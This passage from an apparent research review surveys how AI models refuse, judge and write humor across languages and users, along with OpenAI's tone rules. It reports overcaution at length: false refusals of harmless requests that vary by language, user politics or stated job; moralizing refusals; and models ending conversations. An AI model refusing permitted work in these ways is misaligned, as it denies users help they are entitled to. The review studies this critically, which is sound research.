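A moderator and an assistant also have different options. The moderator usually has to keep or remove a stranger's post without talking to the writer, and a wrong removal can silence a protester. The assistant writes for one reader, can ask what that reader meant, and can choose a milder joke or none. Leaving out an unrequested joke doesn't silence anyone, but refusing to help a user write satire is closer to a wrongful removal.

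When Black friends greet each other with a reclaimed slur, one that its targets have adopted as a friendly term, a good moderation system should leave the greeting up. An assistant should understand the greeting but not repeat it, because it isn't an insider. Training an assistant to recognize a community's banter is therefore a separate task from training it to join in.

An assistant can also sometimes give both readings of a phrase. If a user asks for a translation of a protest sign that says "marg bar Khamenei", the assistant can give the literal meaning, "death to Khamenei", and add that protesters often use the phrase to mean "down with Khamenei".

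## Do assistants refuse differently depending on the language and the user?

How often an assistant refuses a request depends partly on the language of the request and on what users say about themselves. In 2026 tests, one model refused harmless sentences in English but never in Swahili, and others refused far more legal questions once the user claimed to work for a court. No language always gets more refusals, and models differ so much that a result for one is a poor guide to another. Nearly all of this evidence is about safety in general, so it can suggest where an assistant might wrongly refuse a joke, but not how often.

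### How researchers count refusals

A fair comparison needs matched prompts, meaning the same request in two languages, or from two users, with everything else unchanged. It also needs to score harmful and harmless requests separately. A model should decline to explain how to poison a neighbor, but declining to explain how to poison weeds is over-refusal. If half the requests in a mixed set are harmful, a model that refuses 50% of the set could be refusing only the harmful requests or only the harmless ones.

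Over-refusal tests use harmless requests that contain alarming words. For instance, a programmer who asks how to kill a process only wants to stop a program. XSTest, a widely used test, has 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000 produced by automated rewriting. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) says XSTest's designers found that a main cause of false refusals was models reacting to individual words. This could easily spoil jokes, since people often exaggerate by talking about death.

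Researchers have to decide which replies count as refusals. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this misses replies in which the assistant politely changes the subject. A judge model, a second language model used to label each reply, can catch more of these, though it may mislabel replies in a language it handles poorly. Human raters are slower and sometimes disagree. An assistant may also write the joke and then add a paragraph about sensitivity, which some researchers count as a refusal and others don't. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

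### The same request in another language

The clearest difference in refusals between two languages comes from Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the English sentences about a "Black person" and 11.8% of those about an "Asian person".

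Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals because the sentences are neutral. A sentence about what a group "is known for" invites a stereotype, so caution is understandable, but applying it in only one language is hard to defend.

Two weaknesses in the method could affect the comparison. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they detected refusals. If they searched for stock phrases in English, they would have missed refusals in Swahili. They also used Google Translate for the Swahili prompts, and native speakers found errors in the names of some groups. The team argues that the gap doesn't depend on translation quality, but a model might not refuse a prompt if the group's name is garbled. Even so, a few bad translations are unlikely to explain zero refusals in 4,900.

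Gemini's tone also changed with the language, although it never refused. Among its completions that contained a stereotype, the share with a neutral tone rose from 19.8% in English to 40.1% in Swahili, and the share with a positive tone fell from 28.1% to 13.6%. Swahili speakers may therefore get flatter answers than English speakers.

Refusals also vary when a user makes a harmless request about hateful text. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models hateful posts and asked them to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning. Across three English collections, the models refused between about 3% and 32% of the time, counting replies that added needless moralizing as refusals. Five of the models also received posts in other languages. Spanish had the highest refusal rates, above 40% for Gemma 2 9B, and Chinese had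 the lowest, down to 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. But the posts in each language came from different collections, so the Spanish rates may be higher because those posts were nastier.

A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of language. Im and colleagues translated one of the English collections into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini soften the posts, and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The posts were the same, so subject matter can't explain the drop, though the translation may have softened some insults before GPT-4o mini processed them. Im and colleagues suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at detecting toxicity there, not because they judge requests better.

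The gap can be much larger for harmful requests. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small models that anyone can download and run on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the English requests and 5% to 60% of the Somali ones.

The models mostly did not help Somali speakers do harm, although these rates suggest they readily would. Three of the four models usually gave Somali replies that were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. One of them, Aya-23, complied with 17 harmful requests in English and only 4 in Somali.

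Dahir then tried 50 harmless requests in Somali. The best model gave a helpful answer to 32% of them, and the worst to none. Aya-23 refused 34% of the harmless requests, compared with 5% of the harmful ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Dahir labeled the replies to harmless requests by hand, while a judge model labeled most of the replies to harmful ones. Still, Aya-23's refusals in Somali seem to have little to do with whether a request is harmful.

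### What users say about themselves

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) found that an assistant's refusals could depend on the user's football team. For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, they sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Each conversation opened with a short biography of an imaginary user, followed by a request that the model sometimes refused.

The user's politics had a large effect. GPT-3.5 refused requests for a conservative argument or policy 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal ones. It refused requests for a liberal position 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals. Its refusals apparently depended on what each user was likely to want to hear. It also refused requests for forbidden information, such as how people cheat on tests, more often for women than for men, for younger users than for older ones,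 and for Asian Americans than for other ethnic groups.

Some biographies mentioned only a favorite team in American football's National Football League. The more Republican a team's real fan base was, the more GPT-3.5's refusals for its fans resembled those for conservatives (a correlation of 0.42). GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often for every type of request.

The experiment exaggerates the differences a typical user would have noticed, because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not for others. ChatGPT also wrote the biographies, which tended toward caricature: its Asian American characters always named the country their family had come from. When the researchers compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for forbidden information differed significantly between the sets, but refusals of political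 requests did not. The political findings are therefore more reliable than the apparent effects of gender and age on requests for forbidden information.

More recent evidence concerns users' jobs. Kucherenko and colleagues tested four small models that a court could run on its own computers to keep case files private. They took 200 harmless prompts on each of five sensitive topics, such as violence and illegal activity, from OR-Bench. In some runs, the user first claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. Averaging the published rates across the five topics gives these refusal rates in French and German:

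| Model | French, no job stated | French, court job stated | German, no job stated | German, court job stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 46.4% | 16.4% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 12.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.6% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Three of the four models refused more often when users stated their role, which guides to using language models often advise. Stating a role had a large effect on Apertus in French and almost none in German. In English, Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a claim of legal authority than after an instruction to ignore their usual restrictions.

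The researchers then repeated the test on 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments, asking the models to extract the key information. Llama's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English when the user mentioned the court, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Gemma and Qwen almost never refused.

These results concern users' jobs rather than their age, ethnicity or football team, so they don't replicate the GPT-3.5 findings, but they do matter for dark humor. A paramedic who wants a grim farewell speech for a colleague might mention the job to show that they're an insider. If other models treat occupations as these three did, mentioning the job could make a refusal more likely.

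### How assistants say no

Refusing a request threatens both kinds of face that Brown and Levinson described, since it disappoints the person asking and stops them from doing what they wanted. People usually soften a refusal with an apology, an excuse or a hedge such as "I'm not sure I can". In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues examined whether language models do the same. They sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the 3,200 replies, after checking its labels against human labels on a sample of 100.

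Models declined 77% of the requests. Of those refusals, 90% were explicit and none contained a hedge. In 70%, the model gave ethical reasons, which place the fault with the user, while only 6% cited the model's own rules. The model proposed another topic or task in 55% of refusals and gave some safer help in 39%.

Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2024, but in only 0% to 4% by early 2026. Even when requests concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals presented the request as wrong, which could make a distressed person feel more ashamed.

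All of the requests were harmful, so a firm tone was often appropriate. The same tone would be much worse in a mistaken refusal, such as when a user asks for a joke about their own funeral and gets an undeserved moral reproach instead. But Li, Wang and colleagues didn't ask users how they felt about the refusals, and they didn't compare languages.

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government bodies from several countries tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. English refusals tended to open with "I cannot", while Farsi refusals often began with an explanation or offered a legal alternative without an explicit "no". The model judging the replies usually missed a Farsi refusal unless it came at the start.

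A judge like this can make a model seem to refuse more often in one language than another when it doesn't. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 requests in both English and Farsi. If the judge recognizes 95% of the English refusals and half of the Farsi ones, it will count 19 refusals in English and 10 in Farsi. A developer might then try to make the model stricter in Farsi, even though it was already as strict as in English.

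Vij and colleagues suggest that the models have picked up Farsi speakers' dislike of blunt refusals, and that the same may apply in French, Japanese and Korean. This is plausible but rests on little evidence. Only one person evaluated the Farsi replies, and one of the French examples opens with the equivalent of "I cannot provide legal advice", which is as direct as any English refusal. The judge model's problems went beyond one language, since it disagreed with people on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.9% in Farsi.

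One of the disagreements was over a ballad about a Wild West gunslinger who defends a town with illegal ammunition. The judge faulted the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, for endorsing illegal weapons, but accepted the English version, whose hero was called Caleb. One pair of ballads proves little, but a judge that rates the same plot differently in two languages could make the same mistake with satire.

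### When users swear at the assistant

Users can also be rude, and an assistant that mistakes banter for abuse may withdraw from a harmless conversation. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked for hostility in 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a website where people compare models. They first searched for hostile phrases from a list, but when they checked a sample of 78 messages flagged for profanity, only 9 were attacks on the assistant. After correcting for such errors, they estimated that 0.9% of user messages mistreated the assistant, counting threats and attempts to override its rules as well as insults.

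A standard moderation tool mostly flagged different messages. Only about 8% of the messages that it alone flagged as harassment or hate were aimed at the assistant. Many of the others asked the assistant to write something toxic, such as a racist story or joke. Swearing is therefore a poor sign that a user is angry with the assistant, and a harassment flag is not much better.

Zeng and colleagues also found that users were more likely to turn hostile right after the assistant apologized. But assistants often apologize for mistakes, so the mistake, rather than the apology, may have annoyed the user. Models that apologized more received less hostility overall, so the finding isn't a reason to drop apologies from refusals.

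A more recent analysis by the company Searchable covers messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. Its main finding, which Cawley (2026) reports in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, is that about a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. This is compatible with the much lower figure of 0.9%, because many people who lose their temper once in a year also send hundreds of polite messages.

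*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that 52% of hostile messages to chatbots followed errors such as wrong answers or ignored instructions, while 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. Chatbots solved the user's problem in 24% of conversations with insults and 35% of those without, perhaps because difficult problems make both failure and insults more likely.

Assistants respond very differently to insults. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks while scripted users moved from frustration to sustained personal abuse over five messages. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over, without offering a way to resume, in 24 of 48 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, and Claude Fable 5 in none. Claude Fable 5 usually stepped back while saying it could still help, and Grok 4.5 kept working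 in 44 of 48 cases.

Language made little difference overall. The models ended 15.6% of the English conversations and 16.7% of the Chinese ones, though the gap was larger for some models. The insults were meant to be serious, and Guey and colleagues didn't record whether a model answered with humor, so the experiment can't show how these models would treat a user who affectionately calls them a useless toaster.

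### Why refusals differ

The most common explanation is that developers do most of their safety training and testing in English. Zhang and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages often used for training, is about 42.6% English and 0.01% Swahili. A model trained this way could learn both to refuse and to over-refuse mainly in English, as GPT-5.2 did. But models don't always refuse most in English. Gemma 2 9B refused to soften more posts in Spanish than in English, and Llama refused more of the Swiss court paragraphs in German than in English when the user stated no job. Safety training seems uneven across languages, not just heavier in English.

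A more specific explanation is that certain words trigger refusals. GPT-5.2 may have learned to avoid English phrases such as "Black person" without learning to be careful about the subject itself, which would explain why the Swahili versions caused no refusals. In the experiment on hateful posts, names of groups seem to have triggered refusals more than swear words did. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refused posts as in the collections, and the share about religion was 1.49 times as high. In the English collection that models refused most, only about 20% of the refused posts contained a swear word. But "supreme court" isn't an alarming phrase, so the legal results need another explanation. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that models are already close to refusing prompts on sensitive topics, and that a claim of authority is then enough to make them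 refuse.

Weak language ability best explains the Somali results, since a model that can't answer a harmless question can't reliably refuse a harmful one either. It doesn't explain why Apertus treats French and German so differently, because both languages have plenty of training text. A faulty judge doesn't explain that case either, since the researchers read German replies and confirmed that the model had answered. Faulty judges are a serious possibility in Farsi, and in any language where polite refusals are indirect.

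The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. More safety training in Somali would help little if the model can't write Somali, and changing the model won't fix an error in the judge. A developer can find out cheaply which problem it has by having native speakers read a sample of replies.

### What this means for jokes

None of these studies measured refusals of jokes separately. They also mostly tested small or older models, so their exact rates are weak evidence of how often the best assistants of late 2026 refuse. Jokes about nationality, religion, race or politics are the most likely to be wrongly refused, because those subjects already attract false refusals. These include much satire and many jokes that people make about their own group. A Nigerian comedian who asks for help with a routine about Nigerians could be refused in one language and get the routine in another. A tease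 about someone's parking is much less likely to trigger a refusal.

A refusal rate also doesn't capture cases where an assistant agrees to joke but does it badly. If a user asks for a roast and gets a compliment with a pun in it, the response would count as a success under every method described here. Gemini's blander sentences in Swahili suggest that this kind of failure could vary by language too.

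A direct test would be to ask an assistant for the same few things in several languages, such as a roast of a friend, a darkly funny retirement speech for a nurse and a rude chant about a rival team. Native speakers would write each request the way people in their country would put it, because a literal translation of a roast may not sound like one. Other native speakers would then record whether the assistant refused, added a lecture, or wrote something too mild to be funny.

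## How well do language models judge and write humor for different audiences?

To joke well, an assistant has to recognize when a remark is a joke, judge whether a joke suits its audience, and write jokes that people find funny. Researchers usually test these abilities separately. A model could recognize that "Guessing on a four-option test gets you 25" is teasing a student and still misjudge whether the student would enjoy it. Models do best at recognizing jokes and much worse at predicting which ones people will like. Very few studies have asked people from a particular country to rate the jokes a model writes for them.

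Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 short texts for a contest, *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, and had 20 people rate each one for humor and offense. The competing programs detected humor well but had more trouble predicting which jokes would divide the raters, the more important skill for an assistant with users all over the world.

### Judging whether a joke is suitable

*Not All Jokes Land* (Shafiei and Saffari, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on workplace humor. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the jokes, and two men with industry experience sorted 304 of them into offensive, mildly inappropriate, neutral and wholesome. The models then sorted the jokes too, though GPT-4o and Claude each sorted only the other's jokes. The paper scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses jokes in a category or puts the wrong ones there. The models averaged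 about 0.84 for wholesome jokes and about 0.3 for offensive ones.

In one joke, deadlines in "our Italian office" are mere suggestions, like speed limits in Sicily. Two models rated it neutral, while the annotators called it offensive. But the joke doesn't reveal whether the speaker is Italian, and an Italian might tell it to Italian colleagues without offending anyone. Oddly, a Llama model with only one billion parameters did better overall than a Qwen model 72 times its size. The test had only 57 offensive jokes and two main annotators, so the results may reflect those two men's taste as much as the models' ability.

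*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, with 2,000 English and 1,000 Arabic jokes, along with memes and videos. Seven people labeled every item as safe or harmful and divided the harmful items into overt ones, where the offense is obvious, and covert ones, where a reader has to work out the joke to see it. The table gives results for three models on the written jokes. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

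| Model | Language | Covert harm detected | Overt harm detected | Safe jokes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | English | 87.9% | 90.4% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Arabic | 71.9% | 85.6% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | English | 65.3% | 57.3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arabic | 47.8% | 69.4% | 0% |
| ALLaM 7B | English | 88.0% | 98.6% | 44% |
| ALLaM 7B | Arabic | 92.0% | 98.3% | 76% |

ALLaM, a small model specialized for Arabic, detected more of the harmful Arabic jokes than any other model tested, but only because it flagged nearly everything. A developer who chose it for its detection rate alone might end up with an assistant that objects to three-quarters of harmless Arabic jokes. Gemini 3 Pro almost never flagged a safe joke, but it missed more than half of the covert harm in Arabic.

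GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the three in both languages, but it was weakest at detecting covert harm in Arabic. Part of the gap between the languages may come from differences in the jokes, because the Arabic ones weren't translations of the English ones. Memes were harder still. GPT-5.2 detected 88.5% of overt harm in English memes but only 49.7% of covert harm, and less than half of either kind in Arabic memes.

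The labeling guidelines counted a joke as harmful if it had a sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar theme that could cause discomfort, so a pun about taking Viagra to "study hard" was labeled overtly harmful. All seven annotators were native Arabic speakers, five from the Middle East and North Africa and two from North America, and they labeled the English jokes as well. The English scores therefore show how well models agree with native Arabic speakers who know English. Agreement with native English speakers in Britain or the United States may differ.

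Some of the model answers counted as errors are also differences of opinion. GPT-5.2 flagged a joke about fat computers eating "megabytes" for mocking body size, while the annotators saw a harmless pun. Other errors were misunderstandings. In one joke, someone crosses human and goat DNA and gets "thrown out of the zoo". GPT-5.2 called it wordplay about genetics and missed the suggestion of bestiality.

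### Predicting what people find funny

In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) compared models' and people's choices in Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with deliberately tasteless cards. They took 4,947 rounds in which an online player had picked the funniest of ten cards, and gave each round to five models twice. The models picked the player's card 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Two models picked the same card more often, 21% to 45% of the time depending on the pair.

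Position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list, explains some of the mismatch with people. A card chosen for its position can match the player's choice only by chance. When Fettach and colleagues shuffled the cards between the two runs, the models repeated their own choice in only 50% to 63% of rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2 favored whichever card came third, and Grok 4 favored the last.

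Four of the five models also chose cards about bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people, and all five chose cards about politics or identity less often than people did. A formula that used only a card's topic and position, not the sentence the card was meant to complete, predicted Grok 4's choice 36% of the time and GPT-5.2's 17%.

Fettach and colleagues argue that position and topic together explain much of the agreement between models. Topic probably matters more, because they compared one model's choices from the first run with another's from the second, when the cards were in a different order. Two models that both favored the third position would therefore usually have picked different cards. Position bias may even have hidden some agreement.

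Only one player judged each round, so the comparison lacks an important baseline: how often two players would choose the same card. If two players agreed only 20% of the time, a model that matched 18% of choices would predict a player's choice almost as well as another player would. Still, a simple program that always picked the card with the best winning record matched 19.1% of choices without reading the sentence, so the models had room to improve. The players were mostly Western, and the differences between demographic groups were too small to detect in this sample.

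In Oogiri, a Japanese comedy format, performers compete to give the funniest answer to a prompt. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) reports that three models' ratings of such answers correlated only weakly with people's, from 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4. People's funniness ratings were most closely linked to the empathy they saw in an answer, and the models' to novelty. The models also gave high scores to answers that had nothing to do with the prompt. An assistant that favors novelty in this way might choose a surprising joke over one that shows it has understood the user.

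Models can learn an audience's taste when researchers give them examples of it. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, first asked a model which of two jokes was better, without guidance. It agreed with people 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing would get 50%, so either the model tended to prefer the jokes people liked less or the test counted some unusable answers as wrong.

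They then had a model compare each pair on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline, and used people's past choices to weight the features. This method predicted 64% to 83% of choices, depending on the group of raters. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that a small amount of training on human preferences lets a model rank humor at an expert level. When a model judges humor poorly, then, the cause is partly how its developer trained it.

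### Writing jokes, and who rates them

Early chatbots told a narrow range of jokes. In a 2023 experiment that Tikhonov and Ivanov describe, more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25.

For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) ran writing workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Most felt that the models failed as writing aids because the material was bland and full of stale stereotypes. One compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The comedians also objected that safety filters removed the perspectives of minority groups, which some called censorship. Such filters restrict comedians more when their jokes are about belonging to a minority.

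Those workshops used models from 2023, and current ones write far better. The complaint about filtering may still apply, since the models in the card game avoided identity and politics in early 2026. But they were choosing cards that people had written, and an assistant that avoids cards about these subjects might write a good joke about either one when a user asks.

The broadest recent test of joke writing is a 2026 contest in English, Spanish and Chinese. Each program had to write jokes that were about a news headline or included an unusual pair of words, which made it harder to recycle old jokes. People then chose between two jokes at a time. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 teams entered, many with elaborate systems, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt tied for first place in every part.

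Tikhonov and Ivanov's system wrote 50 candidates for each joke and picked one using learned preferences. It ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish, using the same list of humor features in all three languages. But it tied with a simple prompt, so the selection may not have helped much in any of the languages, and the rankings may not be evidence that people share a sense of humor across them.

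The votes can't show how the jokes would do in a particular country, because the results page for the MWAHAHA contest doesn't list the voters' countries. A Spanish-language joke could have won with votes from Madrid but confuse people in Lima. According to the page, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organizers also paid annotators from the recruitment site Prolific.

Other rankings mostly use models as judges. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, had two models judge thousands of contests between English jokes by nine models. GPT-5 came first. Three people also judged 90 pairs, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 out of 1. When the main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was added, agreement was 0.43. The judge thus agreed with the people about as much as they agreed with one another, but this comparison reflects only those three people's taste. Ajayi and Mitra also warn that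 judges trained mainly on Western text may undervalue other traditions of humor.

HumorGen, a small model that Ajayi and Mitra built themselves, came third on one of the ranking's two sets of prompts, ahead of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This surprising result calls for caution because they trained HumorGen on jokes that Llama 3.3 70B had ranked highest (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026, *HumorGen*). The same Llama model was also the main judge in the ranking, so HumorGen may have learned what Llama rewards as much as what people find funny. The second judge produced a similar ranking, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. But when people compared 60 pairs of jokes for the HumorGen project, they were unanimous on only 31.7%, so their judgments don't provide a clear standard for checking the judges.

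### Does learning one culture's jokes help with another's?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning*, asked models to write funny captions for 1,000 pictures, in English for a "Western" audience and in Chinese for an "Eastern" one. GPT-4o's captions scored almost the same for humor (6.76 and 6.74 out of 10), but the Eastern ones scored lower for cultural fit (5.72 against 6.11). Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. Apparently, a caption can be funny in Chinese without drawing much on Chinese readers' shared culture.

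Xu and colleagues then trained a smaller model in stages, and their study is the most direct evidence on whether such skills carry over. Training on 3,000 Western captions raised the model's score for Western cultural fit from 5.49 to 6.13, but its Eastern score only from 5.22 to 5.25. The humor score of its Eastern captions fell from 6.63 to 5.98. It recovered to 6.68 only after a final round of training that included 800 Eastern captions, which also raised their cultural fit to 6.30.

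The model scored worse on Eastern humor after learning Western humor, but the language changed along with the culture, so training only in English may have damaged its Chinese. "Eastern" is also a broad label for captions in one language. People scored only a fifth of the captions, and the paper's main text doesn't give their countries. An American model scored the rest, so its scores may have largely determined what counted as suitably Eastern.

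Research on joke recognition also suggests that skill with one type of humor only partly carries over to others. *One Joke to Rule them All?* (Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf, 2025) trained two small models on one type of English humor and tested them on others. The types were sarcastic customer questions on Amazon, satirical headlines, one-liners and "dad jokes", which are mostly puns. The better model correctly judged whether a text was humorous 91% to 97% of the time for the type it had trained on, but only 51% to 75% of the time for other types. Guessing would get 50%.

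A model trained on dad jokes did fairly well on the other types (68% to 71%), while models trained on the other types did poorly on dad jokes (51% to 62%). Training on several types usually helped, but only by a few percentage points. These figures compare types of joke within one language, not cultures, so they can't predict how well a model trained on British banter would handle Turkish banter. They do show that a model good at one kind of joke may not be good at another.

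How well one group's taste in humor predicts another's also varies. Preferences that Tikhonov and Ivanov's method learned from Reddit votes predicted the choices of two other groups only 51% and 52% of the time, no better than chance. Preferences learned from paid raters predicted the Reddit votes 72% of the time. A developer bringing an assistant to a new country would do better to collect ratings there than to rely on ratings from home, and the caption study suggests that even a modest number of local examples can help.

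### From single jokes to live banter

All of these tests use separate jokes, captions or cards. None has a model banter with a person over several turns, so they can't show whether it would notice that the user had stopped enjoying it. A line that wins a vote among strangers may also be wrong for the person in the conversation. The joke about speed limits in Sicily could delight one Italian user and annoy another, and a model could only judge which was likely from what the user had said earlier.

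The tests are also limited to English, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese, plus one Japanese comedy format. They leave out many languages, including Korean, Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, and mostly treat each language as having a single audience.

A test of live banter could borrow the design that Haugh and Weinglass used to study first conversations between Americans and Australians. Volunteers in several countries would chat with an assistant for 20 minutes in their own language, some with a model that teases and some with a neutral one. Afterwards they would privately mark which remarks they enjoyed and which annoyed them.

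## What do developers tell their assistants about tone, and what has followed?

A model that can write a good insult still needs instructions about when to write one. OpenAI wrote detailed rules about tone, with examples, then deleted most of them in October 2026. Anthropic mainly describes the character it wants its assistant to have. xAI told Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, not to worry about giving offense, and several governments complained about the results.

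### OpenAI's rules of October 2025

OpenAI wanted its assistant to sound, by default, "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend". It wanted users to be able to show the assistant's replies to a coworker, a teacher or a doctor without embarrassment. If a user wrote "Hello", OpenAI approved the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and treated "Yo! What's up?" as a mistake. If the user wrote "yooooooooo", it approved the second reply and treated the first as a mistake.

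This test is less clear than it looks, because a paramedic's crew might enjoy a reply that would horrify a teacher. The comparison also works best in English, where a colleague can be friendly and respectful with the same "you". A German speaker has to choose between the formal *Sie* and the familiar *du*, and offices differ on which one colleagues should use.

OpenAI also asked for "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit", but its examples are more cautious. In one, a user dreads Monday, and the approved reply suggests a good coffee or a playlist. OpenAI rejects a reply that proposes a decadent latte to make Monday "less of a villain", saying it isn't subtle. When a sad user asks how the assistant is doing, OpenAI counts a joke about cosmic rays flipping its bits as pretending to have feelings. Someone who rated replies by these examples might conclude that it is safest not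 to joke at all.

How easily a user can change a rule depends on its level of authority:

| Rule | Level | How a user can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a professional tone and swear only where it clearly fits | Guideline | By hinting, for example with slang |
| Add gentle humor that suits the context | Guideline | By hinting, for example with a businesslike tone |
| Don't direct gratuitous abuse at anyone | User | By asking outright |
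| Don't exaggerate accents | User | By asking outright |
| Don't demean people for their race, religion, gender, disability or similar traits | Root | Not at all |

The rule on abuse is the closest OpenAI came to a policy on playful insults. In its example, a user writes, "I'm a short and balding computer science professor. Roast me." The approved reply makes fun of the user's height and hairline, and a refusal counts as a violation. The reply is fairly safe because it sticks to traits the professor mentioned. It also contains a small piece of dark humor, saying the hairline is receding faster than a calculus student's "will to live during finals".

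Under these rules, the student who got 19% and wrote "Go on, roast me" should get a roast. A student who wrote only "Got 19% lol" should not get abuse, though a mild tease might not count as abuse. Requiring an outright request protects people who would be hurt, but it doesn't fit how friends banter, since they rarely ask for an insult first. A user who affectionately calls the assistant a useless toaster has hinted at banter without requesting it.

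The rule also protects people outside the conversation. When a user complains that a coworker types slowly, the assistant should sympathize without making sarcastic remarks about the coworker, even though many friends would make them.

Swearing is easier to unlock. A user who asks for rap lyrics about cats with an obscenity in every line should get them, but the assistant should refuse a request for "the most original and hilarious racist jokes", whatever the local custom. OpenAI gives two sample refusals. The approved one declines in two sentences and offers jokes that don't mock people for their race. The rejected one says "I can't in good conscience condone racism" and proposes celebrating diversity, which OpenAI calls judgmental and preachy. This example shows what tone a refusal should take, but gives little guidance on how to answer a Nigerian comedian who wants affectionate jokes about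 Nigerians.

### Examples that depend on language or culture

In one example, a user who has said they are in the United States asks in English whether all lives matter. OpenAI wants the assistant to say yes and add that people who rejected the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase. If someone asks in Korean, without that background, the assistant should simply say yes. An English speaker in Lagos should presumably get the plain answer too, because the note depends on context and not on English alone.

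If a user appears on video in traditional dress and asks for dinner recipes, the assistant should ask what ingredients they like, not guess a cuisine from their clothes. It would be a similar mistake to guess a user's sense of humor from their spelling and assume that someone who writes "colour" wants pub banter.

OpenAI's rules distinguish imitating an accent from caricaturing it. If a user asks for an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent, the assistant should give one in a realistic accent. It should not refuse or add a comparison with a tortilla factory. Users can override this rule by asking explicitly, so a Mexican comedian could probably get an exaggerated version, as long as it didn't become demeaning.

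The example closest to irreverence concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions human rights criticisms of their rulings. The rejected answer says that modern courts should probably replace them. OpenAI asks for this kind of respect when the assistant presents "less mainstream" traditions, but jirgas are mainstream to many Pashtuns, so the phrase reflects an outsider's view.

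The examples are often set in the United States. Users want a roommate in Brooklyn, praise Massachusetts, and ask about the electoral college, affirmative action and scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. When someone asks about colleges in "Rochester", the assistant should assume they mean the one in New York and state that assumption.

One user asks whether it's OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved reply names no country and would suit someone in Ghana or Indonesia. The rejected reply is a lecture on marginalized communities and activism. That fault is familiar from American political arguments, but other faults might be more likely to offend a Ghanaian.

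Some examples do cover other countries. In one, an assistant asked about the roster of "the Giants" should consider a Japanese baseball team as well as the teams in San Francisco and New York. But little of this helps someone in Jakarta judge whether a joke is suitably professional.

### The revision of October 2026

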